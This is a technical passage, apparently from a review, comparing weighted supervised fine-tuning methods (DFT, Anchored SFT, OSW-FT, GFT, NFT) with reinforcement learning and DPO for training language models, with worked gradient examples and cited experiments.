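Weighting by token also departs substantially from the derivation, which gives each answer one weight, the probability of the whole demonstration. For 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each, that is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and Wu and colleagues found that such weights left the model almost unchanged. They switched to token weights for numerical stability, citing PPO's use of token-level ratios. But token weights favour likely tokens within an answer, whereas with one weight per answer, an unlikely token would still get a larger push than the likely tokens around it, as in SFT.

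*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the iw-SFT and DFT losses token by token, with a weight of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for iw-SFT and $\pi_\theta$ for DFT. DFT is therefore iw-SFT for a demonstrator who chooses uniformly at random. In the first lever example, where the demonstrator does choose this way, DFT learns to pull the right lever every time, but it converges on the left lever when the demonstrator prefers that one.

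DFT maximizes the average probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated tokens. If 60% of demonstrations continue a given text with "wedding" and 40% with "party", SFT trains the model to reproduce those proportions, while DFT eventually trains it to output "wedding" every time.

### Why the match reward needs no samples

Reinforcement learning samples answers because it does not know in advance which ones will score well. With the match reward, there is nothing to find out. At a given point in the demonstration, the next token earns 1 if it is $y_t^*$ and 0 if it is anything else, so the expected reward is

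$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \mathbf{1}[v = y_t^*] = \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid s_t)$$

The gradient of the demonstrated token's probability, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid s_t)$, is DFT's update. A policy gradient that rewards only the demonstrated token would estimate the same quantity by sampling tokens. If that token has probability 0.01, then on average 99 samples in 100 receive no reward and produce no update, while the other raises the token's logit by 0.99. DFT applies the average, 0.0099, at every step, so sampling would add noise without changing the expected update.

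A baseline would not help either, because it only reduces sampling noise, and DFT has none. For the match reward, then, DFT does everything an advantage-weighted policy gradient could do, with the same compute as ordinary SFT. This is the best argument for the view that demonstrations need only better weights, and it proves the view for that reward. It remains open how much the match reward has in common with the rewards people care about.

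### What the match reward leaves out

The calculation is exact for one token given the text before it, which always comes from the demonstration. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that averaging over the model's next tokens is not the same as training on the model's own answers. A model that gives every demonstrated token probability 0.9 will, when writing freely, depart from the demonstration at about the tenth token on average. DFT has no training signal for what to write after that, because it trains only on prefixes without the model's mistakes. A reward on complete answers would also cover those later tokens.

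The match reward is also zero for good answers that differ from the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration continues with "Therefore", and the model gives that word probability 0.2 and the equally good "So" probability 0.7. SFT lowers the logit of "So" by 0.7, and DFT reduces this error to 0.14 but doesn't remove it.

DFT may be better justified by the arbitrary wording and errors in demonstrations than by policy gradients. A demonstration contains only one of many ways to make a point, so some of its unlikely tokens will be arbitrary choices of wording, and a few will be errors. Wu and colleagues compare DFT to earlier methods for imitation learning from noisy data, which give less weight to actions to which a trained policy assigns low probability. They also found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which a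 model loses little by not copying.

But an unlikely token may also be the one the demonstration was meant to teach. Li and colleagues note that a low probability can mean either that the model lacks some information or that it assigns high probability to a sound alternative. A name, a date or a decisive step in a proof can be just as unlikely as an odd choice of conjunction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DFT reinforces what the model already predicts, and it did worse than SFT when they trained on factual questions.

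Li and colleagues doubt that any weighting of this kind is enough. With a weight of zero or more, the loss on a demonstrated token can raise that token's probability or leave it alone, but never lower it. They therefore train with ordinary SFT, freeze the learned change, and then learn how strongly to apply it at each token and in each part of the network. The strength can be negative, which reverses the change, or greater than 1, which exaggerates it. Their method chooses strengths that make the model's predictions more certain, so it too relies on the model's existing predictions. In their analysis, this helps when the model already leans towards the correct token and does harm when it leans the other way.

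### Anchored SFT

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, place DFT within the lower-bound argument and then try to repair it. They show that DFT, in its whole-answer form, corresponds to choosing a $q$ proportional to the model's probability for each demonstration. The resulting bound is tighter than their bound for SFT whenever the model assigns unequal probabilities to the demonstrations. But the theorem compares the two bounds at the same policy, so it does not establish that training with the tighter one leads to a better policy.

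Zhu and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If one demonstrated token has probability 0.5 and another 0.01, DFT pushes the first up 25 times as strongly as the second, and still 9 times as strongly once the first has reached 0.9. When the two tokens need conflicting changes to the shared parameters, the update favors the more likely one, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. In their medical training runs, DFT moved the model much further from its starting point than SFT did.

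Nothing in these losses holds the model back. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive SFT from an objective with a KL term and find that the term becomes a constant, so it doesn't restrain the updates. They recommend a smaller learning rate. Anchored SFT (ASFT) instead adds an explicit penalty to DFT:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[ \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \big]$$

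Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $s$ runs over positions in the demonstrations. The penalty pushes each token's logit by $\lambda$ times the difference between its base probability and its current one. Most of the experiments use $\lambda = 0.05$. At that value, ASFT raises a demonstrated token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.95, while DFT alone would eventually raise it to 1. The other tokens share the remaining 5% in the same proportions as in the base model.

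The KL penalty does not help the model start learning an unlikely token. At the start of training the policy equals the base model, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the push on a token with probability 0.01 is still only 0.0099. Any benefit on new facts has to come from preventing damage elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with a small multiple $\alpha$ of the SFT loss, which changes each token's weight from $p$ to $p + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the push on the same token is 0.11, eleven times as strong as under DFT. This directly strengthens learning on unlikely tokens and needs no second model, but they found it less reliable than the KL penalty.

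The penalty uses the forward KL divergence, while the one in RLHF uses the reverse. Zhu and colleagues tried both and found that forward KL worked better. The penalty is also computed on the demonstrations instead of the model's own answers, so the method can calculate it exactly without sampling. However, the method requires a second copy of the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, memory use rose from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training took about 24% longer. Freezing the base model and training a small set of added parameters reduced memory use to 41 gigabytes, because one copy could serve as both the reference model and the base of the trained model.

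### Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, also start from the policy gradient, but arrive at nearly the opposite weighting. Their method (OSW-FT) reduces the weight of a demonstration as the model gets better at solving the problem. Let $p_s$ be the model's solve rate. With $p_s$ as the baseline, the policy gradient splits into a part from right answers and a part from wrong ones:

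$$\nabla_\theta J = p_s\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\big[ (1 - p_s) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \big] - (1 - p_s)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[ p_s \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \big]$$

When the model almost never succeeds, the leading factor $p_s$ makes the first part vanish. Wen and colleagues point out that a demonstration removes this obstacle because it supplies a right answer every time. They therefore set the chance of drawing a right answer to 1, which eliminates the second part, and put the demonstration in place of the sampled right answers. This leaves

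$$(1 - p_s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*)$$

To estimate $p_s$, the model writes two answers to each prompt and a verifier checks them. The demonstration's weight is 1 if both are wrong, 0.5 if one is right and 0 if both are right. With a solve rate of one half, these weights occur 25%, 50% and 25% of the time, so their average is correct even though each estimate is crude. With a single answer, the weight could only be 0 or 1. The model trains only on the demonstrations and uses its own answers just to set their weights. But OSW-FT still needs sampling and a verifier, so it fits the view only in part.

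The awkward step is replacing $p_s$ by 1 in one place and keeping it in another. Replacing it everywhere would give every demonstration a weight of zero. Wen and colleagues defend treating the two factors differently by arguing that the dataset determines how often right answers appear, while the policy's solve rate measures how much remains to be learned. They call the result a surrogate gradient and "not an algebraic identity".

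That caution is warranted, because a baseline does not average out for a demonstration, so subtracting one changes what training prioritizes. Wen and colleagues also prove that OSW-FT's updates have a smaller mean square than SFT's. But any weights between 0 and 1 would reduce the mean square, so the result is not evidence that $1 - p_s$ is the right choice.

### Weighting by p or by 1 − p

DFT and OSW-FT are easiest to compare in a case where reproducing the demonstration is the only way to succeed and the answer is a single token. The solve rate then equals the token's probability $p$, and

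$$(1 - p)\, \nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta \log p - \nabla_\theta\, p$$

The first term on the right is SFT's update and the second is DFT's. In this case OSW-FT is SFT minus DFT. The three methods maximize $\log p$, $p$ and $\log p - p$, all of which are highest at $p = 1$, but they spend their effort in different places:

| Probability p | SFT | DFT | OSW-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
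| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The same policy gradient can support both DFT and OSW-FT partly because they treat the probability of sampling the right answer differently. DFT keeps this probability, as reinforcement learning would if the model had to sample the demonstrated token itself, so a token that the model rarely samples gets a small update. OSW-FT replaces the probability with 1, on the grounds that the dataset already contains the answer. DFT is more faithful to the policy gradient, but it also reproduces the slow learning from rare successes that demonstrations are meant to overcome.

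The methods also rest on different assumptions about what a low probability means. DFT assumes that the demonstration may be arbitrary or wrong, which is reasonable when the model is already competent and the data are noisy. OSW-FT assumes that failure means the model has something to learn, and Wen and colleagues state that this requires high-quality demonstrations and a reliable verifier.

DFT's $p$ is the probability of one token after a demonstrated prefix, while OSW-FT's $p_s$ is the probability of solving the whole problem. Suppose the model never solves a problem, and the demonstration has routine tokens at 0.9 and one unlikely token at 0.01. OSW-FT gives the demonstration its full weight, so the unlikely token gets a push of 0.99 and each routine token gets 0.1. DFT gives the unlikely token 0.0099 and each routine token 0.09. OSW-FT's weighting is much better if the unlikely token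 is the decisive step, but DFT's is better if it is just "Therefore" where the model would have written "So". Neither weight can distinguish the two cases, because the demonstration does not show which of its tokens matter.

When a model always solves a problem, it learns nothing from the demonstration under OSW-FT, while DFT still trains it to fit the demonstration's wording. OSW-FT weights problems and DFT weights tokens, so a method could use both weights.

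### Group advantages in GFT

Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), from Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, combines the two ideas in roughly this way. For each prompt it assembles eight answers: one demonstration, three from a stronger teacher model and four from the model itself. Rules score all eight, and GFT standardizes the scores within the group, as GRPO does. The loss is

$$L_{\text{GFT}} = -\sum_k A_k \sum_t C(\pi_{k,t}) \log \pi_{k,t}$$

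where $A_k$ is the advantage of answer $k$ and $\pi_{k,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$. The factor $C$ equals the token's probability, held constant, if that is below a threshold, and 1 otherwise. GFT thus treats unlikely tokens as DFT does and the rest as SFT does.

The group gives GFT other answers to compare the model's own with. Suppose the demonstration and the teacher's answers are right and all four of the model's own are wrong. GRPO, which uses only the model's answers, would have no signal. In GFT, the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one of the model's answers is also right, the advantages become +0.77 and −1.29. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero. The demonstration therefore gets less weight as the model improves, much as in OSW-FT, but GFT also makes wrong answers less likely.

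The threshold is meant to preserve learning from moderately unlikely tokens while restraining the least likely ones, but it creates a sharp jump. If the threshold were 0.1, a token with probability 0.09 in an answer with advantage +1 would get a push of 0.08, and one with probability 0.11 would get 0.89. A decisive step with probability 0.01 would get 0.0099, as under DFT, even if the model had failed the problem every time.

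Half of each group comes from sources other than the policy, so the group mean is not a valid baseline for the policy gradient, although Gan and colleagues call these group advantages unbiased. They also describe SFT as the special case in which the group contains only the demonstration, but under their formula a lone answer's score equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. GFT therefore needs other answers to compare the demonstration with, and a way to score them.

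## The view that a model must learn from its own scored attempts

On a third view, no weighting of demonstrations can replace sampling and scoring. A scored rollout can supply three things that fixed demonstrations lack:

- answers that nobody demonstrated;
- partial answers that the model reaches through its own mistakes;
- a judgement of how good these are.

### A good answer that the data lack

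Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 4, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The training data contain only A and B. If their total weights are $w_A$ and $w_B$, a step of weighted SFT changes the logit of C by the learning rate times

$$-\pi(C)\,(w_A + w_B) = -0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

This can be positive only if a weight is negative. The best available choice is to put all the weight on B, which produces a policy that always answers B and scores 2.

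PPO compares each answer with the policy's expected score of 1.7, so the advantages are −0.7, +0.3 and +2.3. The first updates to the three logits are:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, average of A and B | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weighted SFT, all weight on B | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| PPO, after a rollout of C | −1.15 | −0.92 | +2.07 |
| PPO, average over rollouts | −0.35 | +0.12 | +0.23 |

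PPO raises the probability of B at first because B scores better than average. As C becomes more common, the expected score rises above B's score of 2, so B's advantage turns negative and the policy moves towards always answering C.

In a real model the answers share parameters, so training on B may also raise the probability of C if the two are similar. But it will raise the probability of an equally similar bad answer just as much, because nothing in the loss distinguishes them. A KL penalty towards the starting model slows the fall in C's probability but never lifts it above 0.1. A negative weight on A would raise the probability of C, along with that of every other answer outside the data.

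Both sampling and scoring are necessary in this example. A reward model that scores only the stored answers can move weight from A to B, but never to C. Sampling without scores doesn't help, because the average update is zero when every rollout has the same weight. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves a version of this for SPIN, which trains a model to prefer each demonstration to its own rollout. With a linear loss, the rollouts contribute zero on average, so the expected update is the same as in SFT.

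PPO can raise C's probability only after sampling it. When C has probability 0.1, eight rollouts include it 57% of the time. Suppose instead that C has probability one in a million and A and B share the rest equally. PPO then needs about a million rollouts to sample C once, and meanwhile its updates raise the probability of B. By the time B reaches 99%, C's probability has fallen to about a fifth of its initial value.

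Davis and Recht observe that no policy gradient method can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. In terms of coverage, PPO is therefore better when the model sometimes finds better answers than the dataset contains, and SFT is better when the dataset contains answers the model almost never finds.

### Compounding errors

SFT doesn't train a model to continue text that contains its own mistakes. Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, have studied this problem for decades, mostly with robots and games.

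The standard result is due to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters, then

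$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + T^2 \epsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains informally why errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, $T$. If the learner has probability $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. Suppose it then gets that step and every later one wrong, which is $T - t + 1$ steps in all. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the expected number of wrong steps is 4.9 out of 100 and 368 out of 1,000. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

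The bound describes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers. Ross and colleagues also bound the extra cost when recovery is possible. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the learner errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches *itself*, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 3$, the extra cost over the 1,000 steps is at most 3, instead of 368.

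Ross and colleagues propose DAgger to achieve a low error rate in the situations a learner's own actions lead to. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. Scored rollouts also train a model on situations it reached itself, but they provide only a score, not the correct action.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that without recoverability, even DAgger's corrections cannot improve on the $T^2$ growth in the worst case. Whether language models can recover is disputed. Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to language models, because a model cannot delete a token it has written. That objection is weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer, since a later line can correct an earlier one.

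The best reply from the supervised side is that the square may come from the analysis more than from SFT. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the error on whole sequences of actions instead of multiplying a per-step error by the length. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner falls short of the expert by at most a constant times

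$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses from. The length $T$ does not appear. An answer that receives a single score between 0 and 1 has $R = 1$, so by this result longer answers do not in themselves make imitation worse. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length.

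The result requires log loss, which SFT uses, and the same parameters at every step, which language models have. It also requires that some policy in the class reproduce the expert exactly, which is much less certain when a model imitates people. People also vary in what they do, and Foster and colleagues show that the $T^2$ growth can return when the expert acts at random and rewards come at every step. In their experiments, the shortfall did not grow with length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, and the results on text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

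Their guarantee is also relative to the expert. A perfect imitator of someone who only answers A or B will never answer C, however many demonstrations it sees. Answers missing from the demonstrations are therefore a stronger argument for learning from rollouts than compounding errors are.

Agents that take many actions face both problems at once. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, gives a lower bound on the probability that an agent completes a task of $T$ steps:

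$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - T \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

Here $M$ is how often the agent matches the demonstrated action on stored data, and $\eta$ is the probability that it chooses a valid action nobody demonstrated. $C$ measures how far the situations it reaches differ from those in the data, and equals 1 if they are the same. With ten steps, $C = 1$, $M = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.04$, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. A developer who can measure only $M$ must treat $\eta$ as zero, which lowers the guarantee to 50%. If $\eta$ is 0.04 but $C$ rises to 3, the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%.

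### Why a reward model should add nothing

In RLHF, training a reward model on human comparisons and then training the policy on its own samples, scored by that reward model, usually works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) both found that training on the model's own samples beat training on a fixed preference dataset. The two-stage method does this without any more information about what people prefer. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing the comparisons cannot add such information, and sampling adds none either because the reward model supplies the labels.

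Swamy and colleagues make the puzzle precise using DPO. The formula for the best RLHF policy can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. DPO substitutes the rest into the reward model's loss and trains the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

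Every policy is therefore also a reward model. Suppose that separate reward models can express exactly the same rewards as policies can, and that training finds the optimum in every case. The best reward model is then $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta) = \pi_{\text{DPO}}$$

so the reinforcement learning stage returns the policy that DPO had already found. The proof holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. It does require that the policy class contain the optimum.

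### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues tested where this fails by training small open language models from the Pythia family to summarize forum posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model differed only in having a single linear layer on top.

Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The loss and settings stayed the same. GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 posts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in its revised version, gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

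| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training does not explain the gap. Offline and online DPO trained for the same number of steps, both starting from the SFT model. For the smaller model, a second pass over the human comparisons gained 2.5 points, while a round of online DPO gained 9.6.

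In the online runs, the policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training, and training used an ordinary supervised loss, without PPO or advantages. The experiment therefore supports sampling from the policy and judging the samples, but it gives no reason to prefer PPO's loss once a developer has scored samples.

Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Online training might keep the policy closer to the reference. But both versions used the same penalty.
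- Additional samples might make the optimum easier to find. But almost tripling the amount of online data by adding new prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online DPO still improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries.
- Reward models might generalize better. They did predict held-out comparisons more accurately than policies trained on the same data, and they were better at picking the best of several new summaries. But this only moves the question to why they should be more accurate.

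### Judging may be easier than generating

One argument for this view is that the reward is often a simpler function than the policy that maximizes it. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A learner that favours simple functions, as neural networks seem to, may therefore need far fewer comparisons to learn the judging rule than to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then uses computation, instead of more human data, to turn that rule into a policy.

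DPO does not escape the harder problem by treating the policy as a reward model. A reward model reads a finished answer and gives it one score. A policy must assign a probability to each token before the rest of the answer exists, and the right probability depends on the rewards of every possible continuation:

$$Q(s, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } s, a} \exp r(y)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform, the logits of the optimal policy equal $Q$ up to a constant. Calculating the reward $r$ from the policy is easy, but calculating the policy from $r$ takes reinforcement learning or something equivalent.

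This resolves the puzzle without contradicting the data-processing inequality. The comparisons contain all the information, but a learner with limited data may extract more of it by learning the reward first. Swamy and colleagues also prove that offline training would do equally well if it searched only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. A supervised method could therefore have the same advantage in principle, but they know of no way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model and optimizing against it.

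*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) describes a theorem by Setlur and colleagues that also supports this view, in the case of learning from demonstrations. When experts solve problems in varied ways, the shortfall of a policy that imitates them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples, whereas with a verifier it shrinks as $1/n$. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes at least 100 times the data by imitation, compared with 10 times with a verifier.

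### Tests of the explanation

If judging summaries is easier than writing them, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters chose about equally well among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

They then looked for tasks on which judging should be no easier than generating, so that the online advantage should disappear. One was writing two-word summaries, where planning ahead hardly matters. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than with full summaries. The other task used full-length summaries but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A model could judge by this measure only if it knew the reference, and then it could copy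 it. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are few sensible two-word summaries of a post, so a fixed dataset is more likely to contain the best one, and the coverage argument predicts the same small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the references, so it probably scored summaries poorly and would not have helped under any of the explanations. The explanation also predicts that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to learn the policy directly. In separate runs, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points for every fraction of the dataset. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that the full dataset is still far too small. They may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

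Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. This challenges one step of the argument, that a DPO policy judges less accurately because it must also learn to generate. If that were the reason, the policy should struggle most to judge where generating is hard. Suppose the reference model gives all right answers together a probability of one in a billion, and training triples the probability of each. With $\beta = 1$, every right answer then scores about 1.1 higher than every wrong one, so the policy ranks every pair correctly. It still generates a right answer only three times in a billion.

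Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on pairs of valid and invalid routes. The DPO-style policy ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it generated no valid routes.

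The experiment is a clear case where judging answers is easier than generating them. It also shows that this gap in difficulty need not make a policy less accurate at judging, so the gap cannot by itself explain why Swamy and colleagues' reward models were more accurate. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to how much each score depends on wording. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. A policy's score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

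They tested this by training models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. On the original wordings, both the separate reward models and the policies were always right. On paraphrases, the reward models were still always right, but the policies were right only about 2% of the time. The policies had learned to rank paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement, a more severe form of what happens to answer C. Reward models do not always generalize better, though. When the test moved from general chat to mathematics and code, the policies judged at least as well as the reward models.

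## Whether bad answers must be pushed down

PPO gives below-average answers negative weight, whereas RWR, AWR, SFT on demonstrations and rejection sampling never do. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a verifier or reward model discards the bad ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Du and colleagues count the absence of negative weights as a strength of their supervised method, VAR. Others think the model misses much of what it could learn if training discards its bad answers.

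### How positive weights lower other answers

Because of the softmax, a weight of 1 on a sampled answer lowers the logit of every other answer $v$ by $\pi(v)$ times the learning rate. This pushes down bad answers, but also good answers that the policy did not sample. A weight of −1 lowers the sampled answer's logit and raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose a prompt has two right answers, A and B, with probability 0.2 each, and one wrong answer with probability 0.6. The logit changes are:

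| Update | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of A, weight +1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Rollout of B, weight +1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Rollout of the wrong answer, weight −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average, training on right answers only | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Average, training on wrong answers only | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |

The two averages are identical, as the identity $p\nabla_S + q\nabla_F = 0$ requires, so with unlimited fresh samples negative weights add nothing.

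The individual updates differ, though. Each rollout of a right answer changes the gap between A and B by 1, and chance decides which of them gains. A rollout of the wrong answer raises both equally. Training on right answers alone therefore makes the gap between equally good answers follow a random walk. Nothing corrects this drift, and it continues after the model stops giving wrong answers, because right answers still have weight 1. By then, updates have stopped both in training on wrong answers alone and in training with a mean baseline.

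Negative weights also add noise, but among the wrong answers. If two wrong answers each have probability 0.3, pushing one down raises the other's logit by 0.3. This does little harm when right answers are common. But when the model almost never solves the prompt, nearly all the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers.

A negative weight can also target a rare mistake. If a bad answer has probability 0.01, a weight of 1 on another answer lowers the bad answer's logit by only 0.01, while a weight of −1 on the bad answer lowers it by 0.99.

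### A loss with no lower limit

Du and colleagues object that the weighted SFT loss, $-w \log \pi_\theta(y)$, has no minimum when $w$ is negative. With $w = -1$, the loss is $\log \pi_\theta(y)$, which falls without limit as the probability of $y$ approaches zero. Training can keep reducing the total loss by making one bad answer less and less likely, whatever happens to the good ones.

When SFT raises a token's probability, the gradient shrinks as the token becomes likely. Reversing the sign to lower a token's probability causes a problem because the gradient is then largest when the token has almost disappeared. For example, if a wrong token has fallen to a probability of 0.0001 and two other tokens have probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3, another step lowers the wrong token's logit by almost 1 and raises the others by about 0.7 and 0.3. Since the wrong token already had almost no probability,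 the step mainly makes the policy more confident in whichever other token it preferred, whether or not that token is right.

There are three replies. One is that PPO does not use this loss. Its loss on a token with negative advantage is

$$|\hat{A}_t| \, \max(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon)$$

which can't fall below $|\hat{A}_t|(1-\varepsilon)$, and its gradient is zero once the token has lost 20% of its probability. Another is that the shape of the loss far from the current policy hardly matters if training takes only a small step on each fresh batch. The policy samples a token with probability 0.0001 once in 10,000 times, so the average push on it is tiny. The last reply is to choose a bounded loss. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, write theirs with $\pi$ in place of $\log \pi$, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the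 push on a wrong token fades as the token becomes rare.

The objection therefore holds when training makes many passes over stored answers with a plain minus sign in front of the SFT loss. Stored failures are still attractive as training data, and Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, try to learn from them when distilling a teacher model's reasoning. But learning from them requires some way to stop the downward push.

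### Negative-aware Fine-Tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from wrong answers by ordinary maximum likelihood. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) starts like rejection sampling. The current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes several answers to each question, and a verifier marks them. Let $p$ be the solve rate, $\pi^+$ the distribution of the policy's right answers and $\pi^-$ that of its wrong ones. Every answer is one or the other, so

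$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\, \pi^+ + (1 - p)\, \pi^-$$

Rejection sampling trains the new policy $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi^+$, using the right answers. Chen and colleagues observe that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $p$ are known, so any guess at $\pi^+$ implies a guess at $\pi^-$. They call this the implicit negative policy:

$$\pi_\theta^- = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - p\, \pi_\theta}{1 - p}$$

It needs no second network. NFT fits $\pi_\theta$ to the right answers and $\pi_\theta^-$ to the wrong ones. With $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, the losses are

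$$L_{\text{right}} = -\log \rho, \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = -\log \frac{1 - p\rho}{1 - p}$$

In the example above, $p = 0.4$, and the implicit negative policy initially gives the wrong answer a probability of $(0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.6)/0.6 = 0.6$. To make the wrong answer more likely under the negative policy, training must make it less likely under the real one. If its real probability falls to 0.3, its implied probability rises to 0.8, and at zero it reaches 1. The loss is then at its lower limit, $\log(1 - p)$, which is −0.51 here. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on wrong answers alone would lead to the same optimum, $\pi^+$, as training on right answers alone.

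The proof that NFT matches GRPO takes one differentiation. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to $\rho$ are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{right}}}{\partial \rho} = -\frac{1}{\rho}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{wrong}}}{\partial \rho} = \frac{p}{1 - p\rho}$$

In strict on-policy training, which makes one update per fresh batch, $\rho = 1$ and these become $-1$ and $p/(1-p)$. Now multiply each question's loss by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The results are

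$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

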